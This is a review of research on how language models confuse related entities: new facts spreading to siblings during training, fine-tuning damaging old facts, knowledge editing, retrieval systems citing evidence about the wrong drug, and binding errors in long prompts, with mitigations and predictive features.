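*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found only an extremely weak tendency for models to invent more codes for rarer medical concepts. This is compatible with overshadowing because P compares two facts that compete for the same question. A rare disease with no well-known relative has nothing to overshadow it, but a much more common drug can still overshadow a fairly common one.

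## What happens to related entities when a model learns a new fact?

Developers often add facts to a model after its main training, for instance by fine-tuning it on the manual for a new product. Each added fact can change the model's answers about related entities. If the model has no value for the same attribute of a related entity, it may give that entity the new value. Training may also damage a value the model already has, so that it gets a question wrong that it used to get right.

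### How a new property spreads to a sibling

Sobotka and colleagues studied how a new fact spreads to related entities by using eight invented entities, because nobody can list everything that a model has read about real ones such as robins and sparrows. The invented entities have names such as "bisder" and "ruper" and properties such as "gruffles deakly". They form two groups of four, and each group contains two pairs. Each entity has two properties that all eight share, two that only its group shares, and two that only its pair shares. Entities in the same pair therefore share all six of these properties, entities from different pairs in the same group share four, and entities from different groups share two.

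The entity bisder also has an extra property, which serves as the probe. The training text says that bisder "chubbles bragely" but never says this about its sibling, ruper. The other six entities serve as controls, and each has its own extra property.

The researchers turned all this into sentences using 30 templates, such as "It is known that…". None of the sentences named a category. The researchers then resumed the original training of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion), with the invented facts mixed into the ordinary text. For 5,000 steps, the facts made up four of the 32 passages in each batch, or about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

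The measure of spread is the induction advantage. For the sibling *E*, the probe property *P* and the control properties *C*₁ to *C*₆, it is

induction advantage = average over question templates of [log p(*P* | *E*) − average over *i* of log p(*C*ᵢ | *E*)].

Suppose that after "ruper chubbles", a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "bragely" and 0.05 to each of the six control endings. The advantage is ln 0.20 − ln 0.05, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero would mean that the model is no more likely to give ruper a property of its sibling than a property of a distant relative.

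The probe property spread to the sibling. The models gave the highest probability to facts in their training text, a lower one to the sibling having the probe property, and a much lower one to the sibling having a control property. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the gap between the sibling and the distant relatives disappeared. The models had therefore grouped the entities only by their shared properties.

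Sobotka and colleagues call this pattern "correct" induction because it follows the tree, but it is arguably overgeneralisation. The extra properties all use the same verb and differ only in the adverb, so every entity known to chubble does so in a different way, including both members of each of the other three pairs. A person who noticed this might treat the manner of chubbling as a distinguishing attribute, like a state's income limit, and not extend it to a sibling. The models still made the new value more likely for the sibling.

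The tree also appeared in the models' representations. Sobotka and colleagues took each entity's representation from a middle layer and repeatedly merged the most similar ones. This reproduced the whole tree for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and came close for a 160-million-parameter Pythia. It didn't find the tree in either model before the model had read the invented facts.

### What makes the spread stronger or weaker

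Models trained on more ordinary text before seeing the invented facts usually spread the probe property more strongly, while larger models spread it less. The smallest Pythia and the smaller OLMo 2 had the largest induction advantages in their families, although every model saw the same invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, while a small one benefits more from storing what the siblings have in common. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster.

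This doesn't necessarily conflict with the overshadowing law, in which a popular fact displaces a rarer one more often in larger models, because here the sibling has no stored value to displace. The experiment also kept the amount of data fixed, while developers usually give larger models more, so it's weak evidence that the largest commercial models are safe from this kind of spread.

Once the training data stopped including invented facts, the models began losing both the facts and the pattern of spread within a few hundred steps. When the researchers taught a model one tree of entities and then a conflicting tree with the same names, the old grouping faded, but the new one had a weaker effect than in a model that had never learned the old one. Similarly, if a company reorganised its product lines, a model might still partly group the new versions as the old ones were. But a few statements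 in the prompt that implied a different grouping could override the learned one.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the models saw the invented facts far more often than they would see rare real ones, a problem the overshadowing experiments also had. Sobotka and colleagues put the invented facts in every batch because, in early trials with fewer repetitions, the models failed to memorise even what the text stated. With the much larger batches of the original Pythia run, these facts made up about 0.1% of the tokens. The three probabilities kept the same order but took longer to separate.

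### Why shared properties pull representations together

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain the grouping with a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network computes a hidden representation of an item, such as a canary, and uses it to predict the item's properties. After each example, training adjusts the hidden representation based on the errors in the predicted properties. Two items with the same properties produce the same errors and get the same adjustments, so their representations move together, and only properties on which items differ push their representations apart.

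The network learns the broadest patterns first. If *s* is the strength of a pattern in the data, the time to learn it is roughly

*t* = (τ / *s*) ln(*s* / ε),

where τ sets the speed of training and ε is how weak the pattern is in the network at the start. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 1.5 units of time and one of strength 1 takes about 4.6. In between, the network has learned what siblings have in common but not how they differ.

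During that time it makes errors that look exactly like wrong transfers. Suppose the network learns about canaries, salmon, oaks and roses, and only canaries fly. Its prediction for "can fly" is a sum with one contribution from each pattern:

| Pattern, in the order learned | Canary | Salmon |
|---|---|---|
| What is true of all four on average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals differ from plants | +0.25 | +0.25 |
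| Birds differ from fish | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

After learning the first two patterns, the network predicts 0.5 for flying for both the canary and the salmon, although no training example pairs salmon with flying. The salmon's value drops to zero once the network learns the difference between birds and fish. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a hidden layer never goes through this stage. Two formulations of venlafaxine share far more than a canary and a salmon do, so the pattern that separates them is much weaker. If a model's training data contains little about the slow-release version, training may end before the model learns the difference.

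The theory also predicts how far a new fact will spread. If somebody teaches the network that item *i* has a new property, and training changes only the weights that lead to that property, the network's prediction for item *j* is

(**h**ᵢ · **h**ⱼ) / |**h**ᵢ|²,

where **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the hidden representations. When they have the same length, this is their cosine similarity. When they don't, the formula differs from Sloman's, in which properties pass easily from a well-known animal to a little-known one. Here the denominator belongs to the item with the new property, so if the little-known item has the shorter representation, a new property passes more easily from it to the well-known one. This may matter little in language models, which rescale their representations to a standard length at every layer.

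The network is much simpler than a language model, with no attention and no text input. Sobotka and colleagues' trees are the evidence that the network's main prediction about representations holds in real models, but their study didn't check for temporary errors like the flying salmon.

### When facts fail to spread

Models sometimes fail to apply a new fact to related entities when they should. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles about it. If the articles said that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, the model should have concluded that gruds are rony. The wrong options in the test were true of other things in the hierarchy, so the model couldn't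 rule them out as unfamiliar.

The fine-tuned model was worse at this than the original model with the articles in its prompt. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the name of the parent category, and putting the articles in the prompt barely helped with those. Results improved in many cases when the training text also included inferences that a model had drawn from the articles.

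The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Sobotka and colleagues measured which of several unlikely endings became more likely, while Lampinen and colleagues measured whether the right answer ranked first. The text also said more about some entities than others. It stated six properties that Ruper shared with its sibling, but gave only a parent for the hardest categories. If representations become similar because entities share properties, a new product whose manual repeats most of its predecessor's text should pick up more of the predecessor's attributes than one that the training text only assigns to the same product line.

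### How new facts damage old ones

Models already store values for most entities that people ask about. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested what happens to those values when a model learns new facts. They sorted real questions, such as what a country's capital is, by whether the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model always or never answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and held out some other known facts for testing.

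The model learned the question format within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then answered 93% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts, whereas it stayed at about 96% when the training set contained no new facts. The drop was larger for facts the model had known less firmly, from about 64% to 43%.

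Training on unknown facts might teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know, the new facts might use up limited storage, or they might interfere with old facts that have similar representations. To distinguish these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some places had city-like names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

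The model learned every new fact, whether it used city-like names or identifiers. After a million facts, however, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with city-like names and by only 0 to 4 points with identifiers. A general habit of answering and a shortage of storage should both have grown about equally in the two cases, so neither seems to explain the gap. Whether the countries were real, invented or random labels made almost no difference, with losses of 38 to 41 points for city-like names and about 4 for identifiers.

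Names partway between city-like names and identifiers gave intermediate results. The researchers made them by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representations of the names with those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type.

| Type of new name | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
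|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The comparison covers only four types of name, which also differ in how much their spelling resembles a city's. But the similarity was measured before fine-tuning, so the damage can't have caused it. The representations of real places also moved more when the new names were city-like. Their average cosine distance from where they started reached about 11%, compared with about 5% when the new names were identifiers. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on factual questions fell from 100% to 11.3% as the training text became more crowded with similar facts.

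Kaplan and colleagues counted the answers that the model lost but don't report what it answered instead. Placing Milan in Greece after learning that Bergadena is in Greece would be a wrong transfer, whereas placing it in a country that no similar new name belongs to would be an error without a transfer. The runs that used random labels as countries could settle part of this, because a model that placed Milan in a made-up country could only have got that label from the new facts.

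### New values that turn up in other answers

There is better evidence that models can apply the new value itself to other entities. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught models one short, strange text at a time. After learning a text that said joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, in some cases replacing answers it had been confident about.

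When a model learns a new fact, a keyword from the training text can also become more likely in other sentences on the same theme, an effect called priming. The priming score is how many times more likely the keyword becomes. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that sentence contributes a score of 100. Across 1,320 texts built around 12 keywords, the best predictor of the score was how surprising the keyword had been before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and more predictable ones caused very little. The pattern held in Gemma, Llama and PaLM 2.

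These sentences are about the same kind of attribute, though sand and joy aren't closely related. The word spread much less to sentences about jobs or countries. A new income limit for New York could therefore affect answers about other states both because the states are similar and because the question is the same. Sun and colleagues didn't vary how similar the entities were, so their results don't show how much each factor contributes.

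### A memory with overlapping keys

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model as a simple memory. It stores each fact as a pair, a key (the subject's representation) and the direction of its answer. To answer a question about a subject, it scores every possible answer:

score of answer *y* for subject *x* = sum over stored facts of (match between *y* and the stored answer) × (match between *x* and the stored subject).

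Keys overlap, so every stored fact contributes a little to the answers about similar subjects. If all the keys were at right angles, only a subject's own fact would affect the answers about it.

Fine-tuning writes into the same memory. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact with subject *j* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

η × ⟨**u**_y, **u**_a − **ū**⟩ × ρ.

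Here η is the learning rate, **u**_y is the direction of answer *y*, **u**_a is the direction of the new fact's answer, **ū** is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts for *j*, and ρ is the cosine similarity between the two subjects' keys. The old subject appears only in ρ, so ρ determines which old facts the write affects. The strength of the write depends on the answer.

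Suppose Italy, the right answer for Milan, leads Greece by a margin of 1, and each new fact about a place in Greece makes a write of strength 0.5. At a cosine of 0.7, each write adds 0.35 to the score of Greece for Milan, so the third write brings the total to 1.05 and flips the answer. At a cosine of 0.1, each write adds only 0.05, so 20 writes produce a tie and the 21st flips the answer. A fact with a margin of 0.3 would flip after a single write at a cosine of 0.7, which may be why the facts that Qwen knew less firmly were damaged more.

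In this example all the new places are in Greece. If the new places are spread over many countries, as in the experiment, the pushes partly cancel. Their typical total then grows with the square root of the number of writes, as in a random walk. With the same strength and margin, it takes about 8 writes at a cosine of 0.7 and about 400 at 0.1. The general result is that the probability of forgetting a fact depends on

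margin / (η √(*S* / *d*)),

where *d* is the length of the representations and *S* is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject. The smaller this ratio, the likelier the fact is to be lost.

The formula ranks the four types of name correctly, but it fails when one uses the measured cosines to compare different numbers of names. A million identifiers at a cosine of 0.45 give an *S* of about 200,000, while 10,000 city-like names at 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. This may be because much of the 0.45 is background similarity, which almost any two names have at that layer. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and use only the ranking of the overlaps.

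The formula also helps explain why surprising facts spread further. If the model already expects the new answer, **u**_a and **ū** are nearly the same and the write is close to zero. But this can't fully explain Sun and colleagues' threshold of one in a thousand, because a first write is almost as strong at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.0001. The less likely answer probably needs more writes before the model learns it.

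### Old facts that come back

A fact that a model can no longer produce may still be in its weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) trained a model on two sets of biographies of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from the range of answers used in B. Recall of set A collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model never saw set A again, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both ranges, recall of both sets declined steadily.

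The explanation uses a similar memory, in which each key has a part that all subjects share and a part specific to its subject. When all the new answers lie in one region, the errors on the new facts push every representation in the same direction through the shared part. The model then favours that region for everybody, including the people in set A. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so the common shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual. If that part has size 1 and the shift grows to 3, rescaling to length 1 leaves the individual part at 1/√10, or about 0.32.

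The shift stops helping once the model has learned the new people individually, because it now hides their answers too. Training therefore reverses the shift, and the answers for set A reappear. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from their model, the collapse didn't happen. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts.

The slow decline at the end is closer to wrong transfer. In the simple memory, each old representation drifts towards the answers of the new subjects whose keys most resemble its own. These small changes differ for every fact, so nothing reverses them.

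Palit and colleagues' account may also explain why the identifiers did so little harm at a cosine of 0.45. Kaplan and colleagues spread their invented places roughly evenly over the countries, so the pushes through the part that all names share would have mostly cancelled. A narrower set of new facts might be riskier. If a health agency fine-tuned a model only on states with low income limits, the model might give limits that are too low for every state, at least for a while. Testing only after the model recovers could miss these temporary errors, while testing it earlier would exaggerate the permanent damage.

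### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy. They then train on the full set with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (difference between the model's predictions and the frozen copy's).

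The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ is 1. The penalty applies only to the questions in the training set, so it protects facts such as which country Milan is in only indirectly.

If the model doesn't need new facts, a simpler method is to update only the attention layers and freeze the MLPs. The table gives final accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

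| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without new facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2 and lowered accuracy on the new facts by about one point. Methods that limit how far the weights move did much worse, with at most 83.4% of old facts still correct. Under the memory account, this may be because a limit on the weights treats all changes of the same size alike, while a penalty on the predictions acts directly on the scores through which interference causes errors. Applying the penalty to only the copy's 76 most likely tokens worked nearly as well as applying it to all of them, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

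The results for attention-only training are less clear in larger models. According to an appendix, limiting updates to the attention weights wasn't enough to protect old facts in the two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but limiting them to a single type of attention weight was.

Both methods also helped with Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on old facts ended at 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, compared with a peak of 86.9%. The test had only 229 facts, so self-distillation's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is about 13 answers.

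Neither method has reported results on close siblings, and self-distillation could backfire there. If the frozen copy answers a question about the slow-release tablet with the ordinary tablet's schedule, the penalty pulls the model back towards the error that the new training is meant to correct. Sun and colleagues tried two other remedies. One rewrites the text so that the surprising word comes up more gradually, and the other skips the largest weight updates. They reduced priming by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the new text.

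### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing methods change a few of a model's weights to replace one fact, without a full round of training. The edit should change some related answers but not others. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) lists three aims. The model should give the new answer (efficacy), apply it beyond the exact wording of the edit (generalisation), and leave unrelated knowledge alone (locality).

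Tests of knowledge editing check whether a model updates the facts that depend on an edit and leaves other facts unchanged. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), an editor changes who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model should then give a new answer for the profession of Prince's sibling, but its answers about Prince's other attributes should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) changes the US president and checks that the model's answers about the country's capital and currency stay the same. *TAXI* (2024) edits categories. If an editor reclassifies a pitbull as a cat, the model should give it a cat's properties.

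Current editing methods tend either to apply a new fact to reworded questions or to leave other answers unchanged, but not both. *ALOE* (2026) compares several methods on three test sets. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a method called ROME applied its edits to reworded questions, but its score for leaving other answers unchanged, known as locality, was 0.20 or lower out of 1. A newer method, AlphaEdit, handled reworded questions well on Llama 3 but scored only 0.33 to 0.58 for locality. *ALOE*'s own method scored at least 0.98 for locality on every model and test set, but it gave the new answer to only 22% to 47% of the reworded questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found that edits to older GPT-2 models can also leave them with contradictory facts.

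The Prince and president examples concern preserving other attributes of the edited entity. A more useful test for wrong transfers would be to change New York's income limit to 410% and then ask the model for New Mexico's. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) come closer to this by studying how an edit affects other facts, related or not. Before editing a fact, they take the model's representations of its subject and another fact's subject at one middle layer and compute their cosine similarity. After the edit, they measure how much the model's output for the other fact has changed.

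Across five editing methods and three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, facts changed more when their representations were more similar to that of the edited fact. The rank correlations between similarity and size of change were 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly. An older method, which compares how training on each fact would change the weights, had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.69. The high figures are partly due to how the researchers chose their 1,000 pairs of facts per model. They included a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise a correlation. The researchers also measured the size of each change, not whether it made the answer wrong, so a fact can count as strongly affected even if the model still answers correctly.

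## Does supplying the right document prevent the confusion?

Retrieval-augmented generation puts the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model's weights as fine-tuning and knowledge editing do. When somebody asks how often to take venlafaxine XL, a program searches a collection of documents, such as drug leaflets, and copies the best-matching passages into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with citations.

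Supplying the right document should prevent many wrong transfers. If the XL leaflet is in the prompt, it matters less that the training text was mostly about the ordinary tablets, because the model has a written value to copy. The models in the NHS and drug-name studies had no such value. The reader can also follow the citation and check it.

But an answer can cite its sources correctly and still mislead. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, examined health answers from Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, two search services that work this way. When they searched for 13 disputed diagnoses by name, both services always mentioned the dispute. When they searched for their symptoms instead, AI Overview mentioned it 56% of the time and Perplexity 69%. Besides these omissions, they found that answers to searches about trans men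 included information about trans patients who were assigned male at birth, which is closer to a wrong transfer.

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied this kind of error in medicine. They call an answer "deceptive grounding" when it presents clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question. Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X slows a lung disease, and the search finds a trial in which a related drug, Y, helped 40% of patients. An answer that reports the 40% as a result for X and links to the trial is deceptive grounding. The figure and the trial are both real. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the reader and does not imply intent.

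Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models with a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions in combination to measure the effect of each. Under the most misleading conditions, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Models with extra training on medical text reached 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialisation makes the error more common.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, also found that medical models did worse than general ones, using a broader set of tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 51.3% for four medical models and 76.6% for seven general ones. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is probably much larger than the medical models, so size may explain part of the gap.

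Caruzzo and colleagues then removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The attribution errors disappeared, but the models made up evidence instead. Deleting a related drug's documents is therefore not enough. The model also needs evidence about the right drug, or its answer has to state that none was retrieved.

The benchmark was built to provoke errors, so its error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In a deployed system, the researchers found deceptive grounding for 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs, or about 58. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, likely because a new drug has few documents of its own while older related drugs have many.

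### Why the usual checks miss it

Automated checks of these systems mostly test whether each claim in the answer appears in a retrieved passage and whether the citation leads to that passage. "In a phase 3 trial, 40% of patients improved" passes both tests because it accurately reports the trial of Y. It is still the wrong answer to a question about X, but the checks don't compare the document's subject with the question's.

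Checking individual names and numbers doesn't necessarily help. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, match every name and number in an answer to the best supporting passage. Part of the score for a number is

numbers found in both the claim and the passage / numbers found in either.

If the answer and the passage both give only "40%", the ratio is 1/1, the maximum. The method adds a bonus when the passage contains key terms from the question, but the leaflet for ordinary venlafaxine also contains the word "venlafaxine". With Llama 2, the method separated supported from unsupported answers with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. It was designed to catch details the passage doesn't support, but a passage about a sibling entity does support that sibling's details.

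Models may also cite a document because a name in it matches the name in the question. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They patched activations between the two runs to see what made the model cite. A match between the name in the question and the name in the document had a large influence, but the model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The irrelevant documents were about unrelated things, so the experiment didn't test documents about sibling entities, but a model that relies on matching names would probably cite the wrong venlafaxine leaflet as readily as the right one.

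### When the search finds the sibling

Deceptive grounding can arise either when the search returns only the sibling's document or when it returns the right document but the model takes the value from the wrong place. Researchers can tell which happened by reading the retrieved passages.

Similar names can make a search return the wrong entries. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a system that applies an expert's correction of one entry in a drug database to related entries. Its search returned 139 wrong entries, each because one name contained all or most of another.

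| Drug the expert corrected | Drugs the search also returned | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|
| Tretinoin | Isotretinoin | 43 |
| Tetrabenazine | Deutetrabenazine, valbenazine | 30 |
| Dextroamphetamine | Lisdexamfetamine | 28 |
| Rutin | Ibrutinib, zanubrutinib, acalabrutinib | 28 |
| Citalopram | Escitalopram | 8 |
| Ibrutinib | Remibrutinib | 2 |

Most of these pairs are closely related, but rutin, a plant compound, resembles the three cancer drugs only in spelling. The system then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct, so the search errors ended up in the database.

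Product versions cause the same problem. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) tested methods for finding listings of the same item in a dataset full of products whose descriptions differ only in details such as version number or capacity. Five simple methods found 66% to 72% of the true matches, but only 3% to 11% of what they returned was correct, partly because the search returned a fixed number of candidates for every product, including those with few real matches. A chatbot's search can have the same flaw. If it always supplies ten passages and only one describes the right phone, the other nine are about something else, and the best matches among them usually describe closely related models.

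A search can also return results when it should return none. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) tested systems that look up African businesses, including one that had no way to verify an individual company by name. That system received 66 requests to verify a company and started no research on 45. On the other 21 it ran a general search, and in 20 of those it reported companies other than the one named, sometimes more than a dozen.

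Finding the right document is harder when a question names two entities. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025), a system identified 46 of 50 pregnancy-safe drugs as safe. When asked about pairs of drugs, it found the evidence for 29 of 50 dangerous combinations and called the other 21 safe.

### How a model connects a value to a name

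Even if the search works and the prompt contains both schedules (twice a day for ordinary venlafaxine and once a day for the XL version), the model still has to connect each schedule with the right product. Researchers call this binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model gives each entity and its attribute a shared internal label, called a binding ID. The XL product and "once a day" might both carry label 2. To answer a question about XL, the model would then retrieve the attribute with the same label. When the researchers swapped the stored activations of two attributes, the model still matched each one to its original entity, as this account predicts. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that activations also record the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that altering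 this order information changes which attribute the model retrieves.

Order works well for short lists only. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 entries and found three signals:

- The positional signal leads to an entry by its place in the list, such as the second.
- The lexical signal leads to the entry that contains the name in the question.
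- The reflexive signal leads directly to the answer, here "once a day".

With 20 entries, the positional signal controlled the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and was spread over neighbouring entries. In a long table of tablet strengths, the neighbouring entries are related products, which the model could confuse.

### When the connection fails

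Adding entries makes binding less reliable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists that assigned a task to each entity, then asked for one entity's task. They measured *K*₅₀, the number of entries at which recall has fallen halfway to chance. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, it followed

*K*₅₀ = *c* × *N*^0.82,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore raises *K*₅₀ by a factor of about 1.8. In a rougher test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the halfway point came at a median of 3 entries for older models and 16 for newer ones.

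The evidence is mixed on whether similar names make binding worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that overlap between entities' representations barely improved predictions of which questions a model would get wrong, once they accounted for the entity's position in the list. When the model was wrong, its answer belonged to the most similar entity 12% to 19% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But they drew the entities from a general pool of words, not from groups of near-identical names, so the entities had little resemblance that could cause errors.

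Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, used look-alike labels that shared up to three of four words. "Tylenol Regular Strength" and "Tylenol Extra Strength" are labels of this kind. Enouen and Galhotra first measured the three signals in 22 models and found that models of the standard design relied mostly on position, while several newer designs relied more on the lexical and reflexive signals. One newer design, which limits information about position to the layers that attend to nearby text, did better than the standard design at collecting several relevant items from a long prompt but worse at telling similar labels apart.

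Sometimes the model has the right connection but doesn't use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes to identify the correct task in a list of eight from a model's activations. On questions the model got wrong, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found a similar problem in a memory test that asks whether an item matches the one a set number of places earlier. On most of the matches that models missed, the relevant attention heads were attending to the right item, but competing items interfered with the decision.

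These are mostly small models. The largest in *Legible Failures*, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, so a list of eight unrelated words is not much of a test for a model of that size.

Model size helps less when a prompt gives several successive values for the same thing, as old and new editions of a manual do. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and found that accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the interfering material doubled. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) examined about 15,000 errors by 54 models in such tests. Fewer than 1% were values that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In the rest, the models returned a value from the wrong place in the sequence or, in many cases, no value.

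*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that held several editions of building regulations. The system attributed a 7.5-metre limit to the 2019 edition, although the 2026 replacement governs. The limit itself was correct because both editions contain the same number. In a more dangerous mistake, the system presented a 2026 rule for tall blocks as already in force, even when it cited the 2026 booklet. It answered correctly when asked directly whether a particular provision was in force.

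### What reduces each error

Matching whole names would have removed all 139 wrong entries in the drug database, because "tretinoin" and "isotretinoin" are different words. It wouldn't separate ordinary venlafaxine from the XL version, because they share a generic name, and it would miss a leaflet filed under a brand name such as Vensir XL. A product code unique to each formulation would solve both problems if the system can work out which code the user means.

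The best-measured remedy for deceptive grounding is to check whether the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question. In Caruzzo and colleagues' test, this check caught 98.7% of the deceptive answers, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were deceptive. At those rates, if 78 of 1,000 answers were deceptive, the check would catch about 77 and wrongly flag two or three others.

The check has to compare the entity in the source with the one in the question. The business-search system in *Attribute or Abstain* also had verification steps, but they examined each company it found without connecting it to the one the user had named, and they didn't reduce unsupported claims. For drug formulations and editions of regulations, checking only the name of the drug or regulation isn't enough. The system that cited the 2026 booklet would pass such a check even though it gave a rule that wasn't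 yet in force.

Binding errors need a different remedy, because the right passage is already in the prompt. The results on list length suggest supplying fewer passages and leaving out siblings that the question doesn't mention. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also use them to correct some errors. When their probe's answer differed from the model's, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted the activations towards the probe's answer, which raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average across eight models. This also made some correct answers wrong, and the share that stayed correct ranged from 64% to 97% across the models.

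When no document covers the entity, the system should report that. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) includes a question about the effect of the heart drug amiodarone on the protein EGFR. The ChEMBL database has no data on this effect. The paper's drug-information agent answered "I don't know", while a competing system gave a precise measurement and a record number.

Refusals are easy to overrate, though. *Attribute or Abstain* counts a request as an abstention when the business-search system did no research on it. There were 45 such requests, 19 of them about fictitious companies. The system did search for five other fictitious names, and it answered about all five.

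## Which measurable features predict a wrong transfer?

An organisation that runs a chatbot can't check every answer, so it would help to know in advance which questions are likely to make the model answer with a related entity's attribute. Earlier studies suggest eight measurable features that might predict this.

| Feature | Main evidence | Causal or correlational | Measurable before asking the model? |
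|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the entities | Rodriguez and colleagues' models extended invented properties more readily to similar things | Correlational | Yes, from people's ratings or written descriptions |
| Shared parts of names | When Mo and colleagues swapped the endings of drug names, answers followed the ending | Causal for drug classes, but only a few cases of wrong transfer | Yes, from the spelling |
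| Shared category | When Sobotka and colleagues removed siblings' shared properties from the training text, the extra spread between siblings disappeared | Causal, for invented entities | Yes |
| Popularity ratio | When Zhang and colleagues raised it in training data, models gave the popular answer more often | Causal for artificial data, correlational for real facts | Roughly, from page views or word counts |
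| Overlap of representations | Kaplan and colleagues' new place names did more damage when they overlapped more with real cities | Partly causal, because the names also differed in spelling | Yes, if the model's activations are available |
| Confidence in the stored fact | Hu and colleagues' models made fewer errors when they knew the relevant facts | Correlational | No, because somebody has to ask related questions first |
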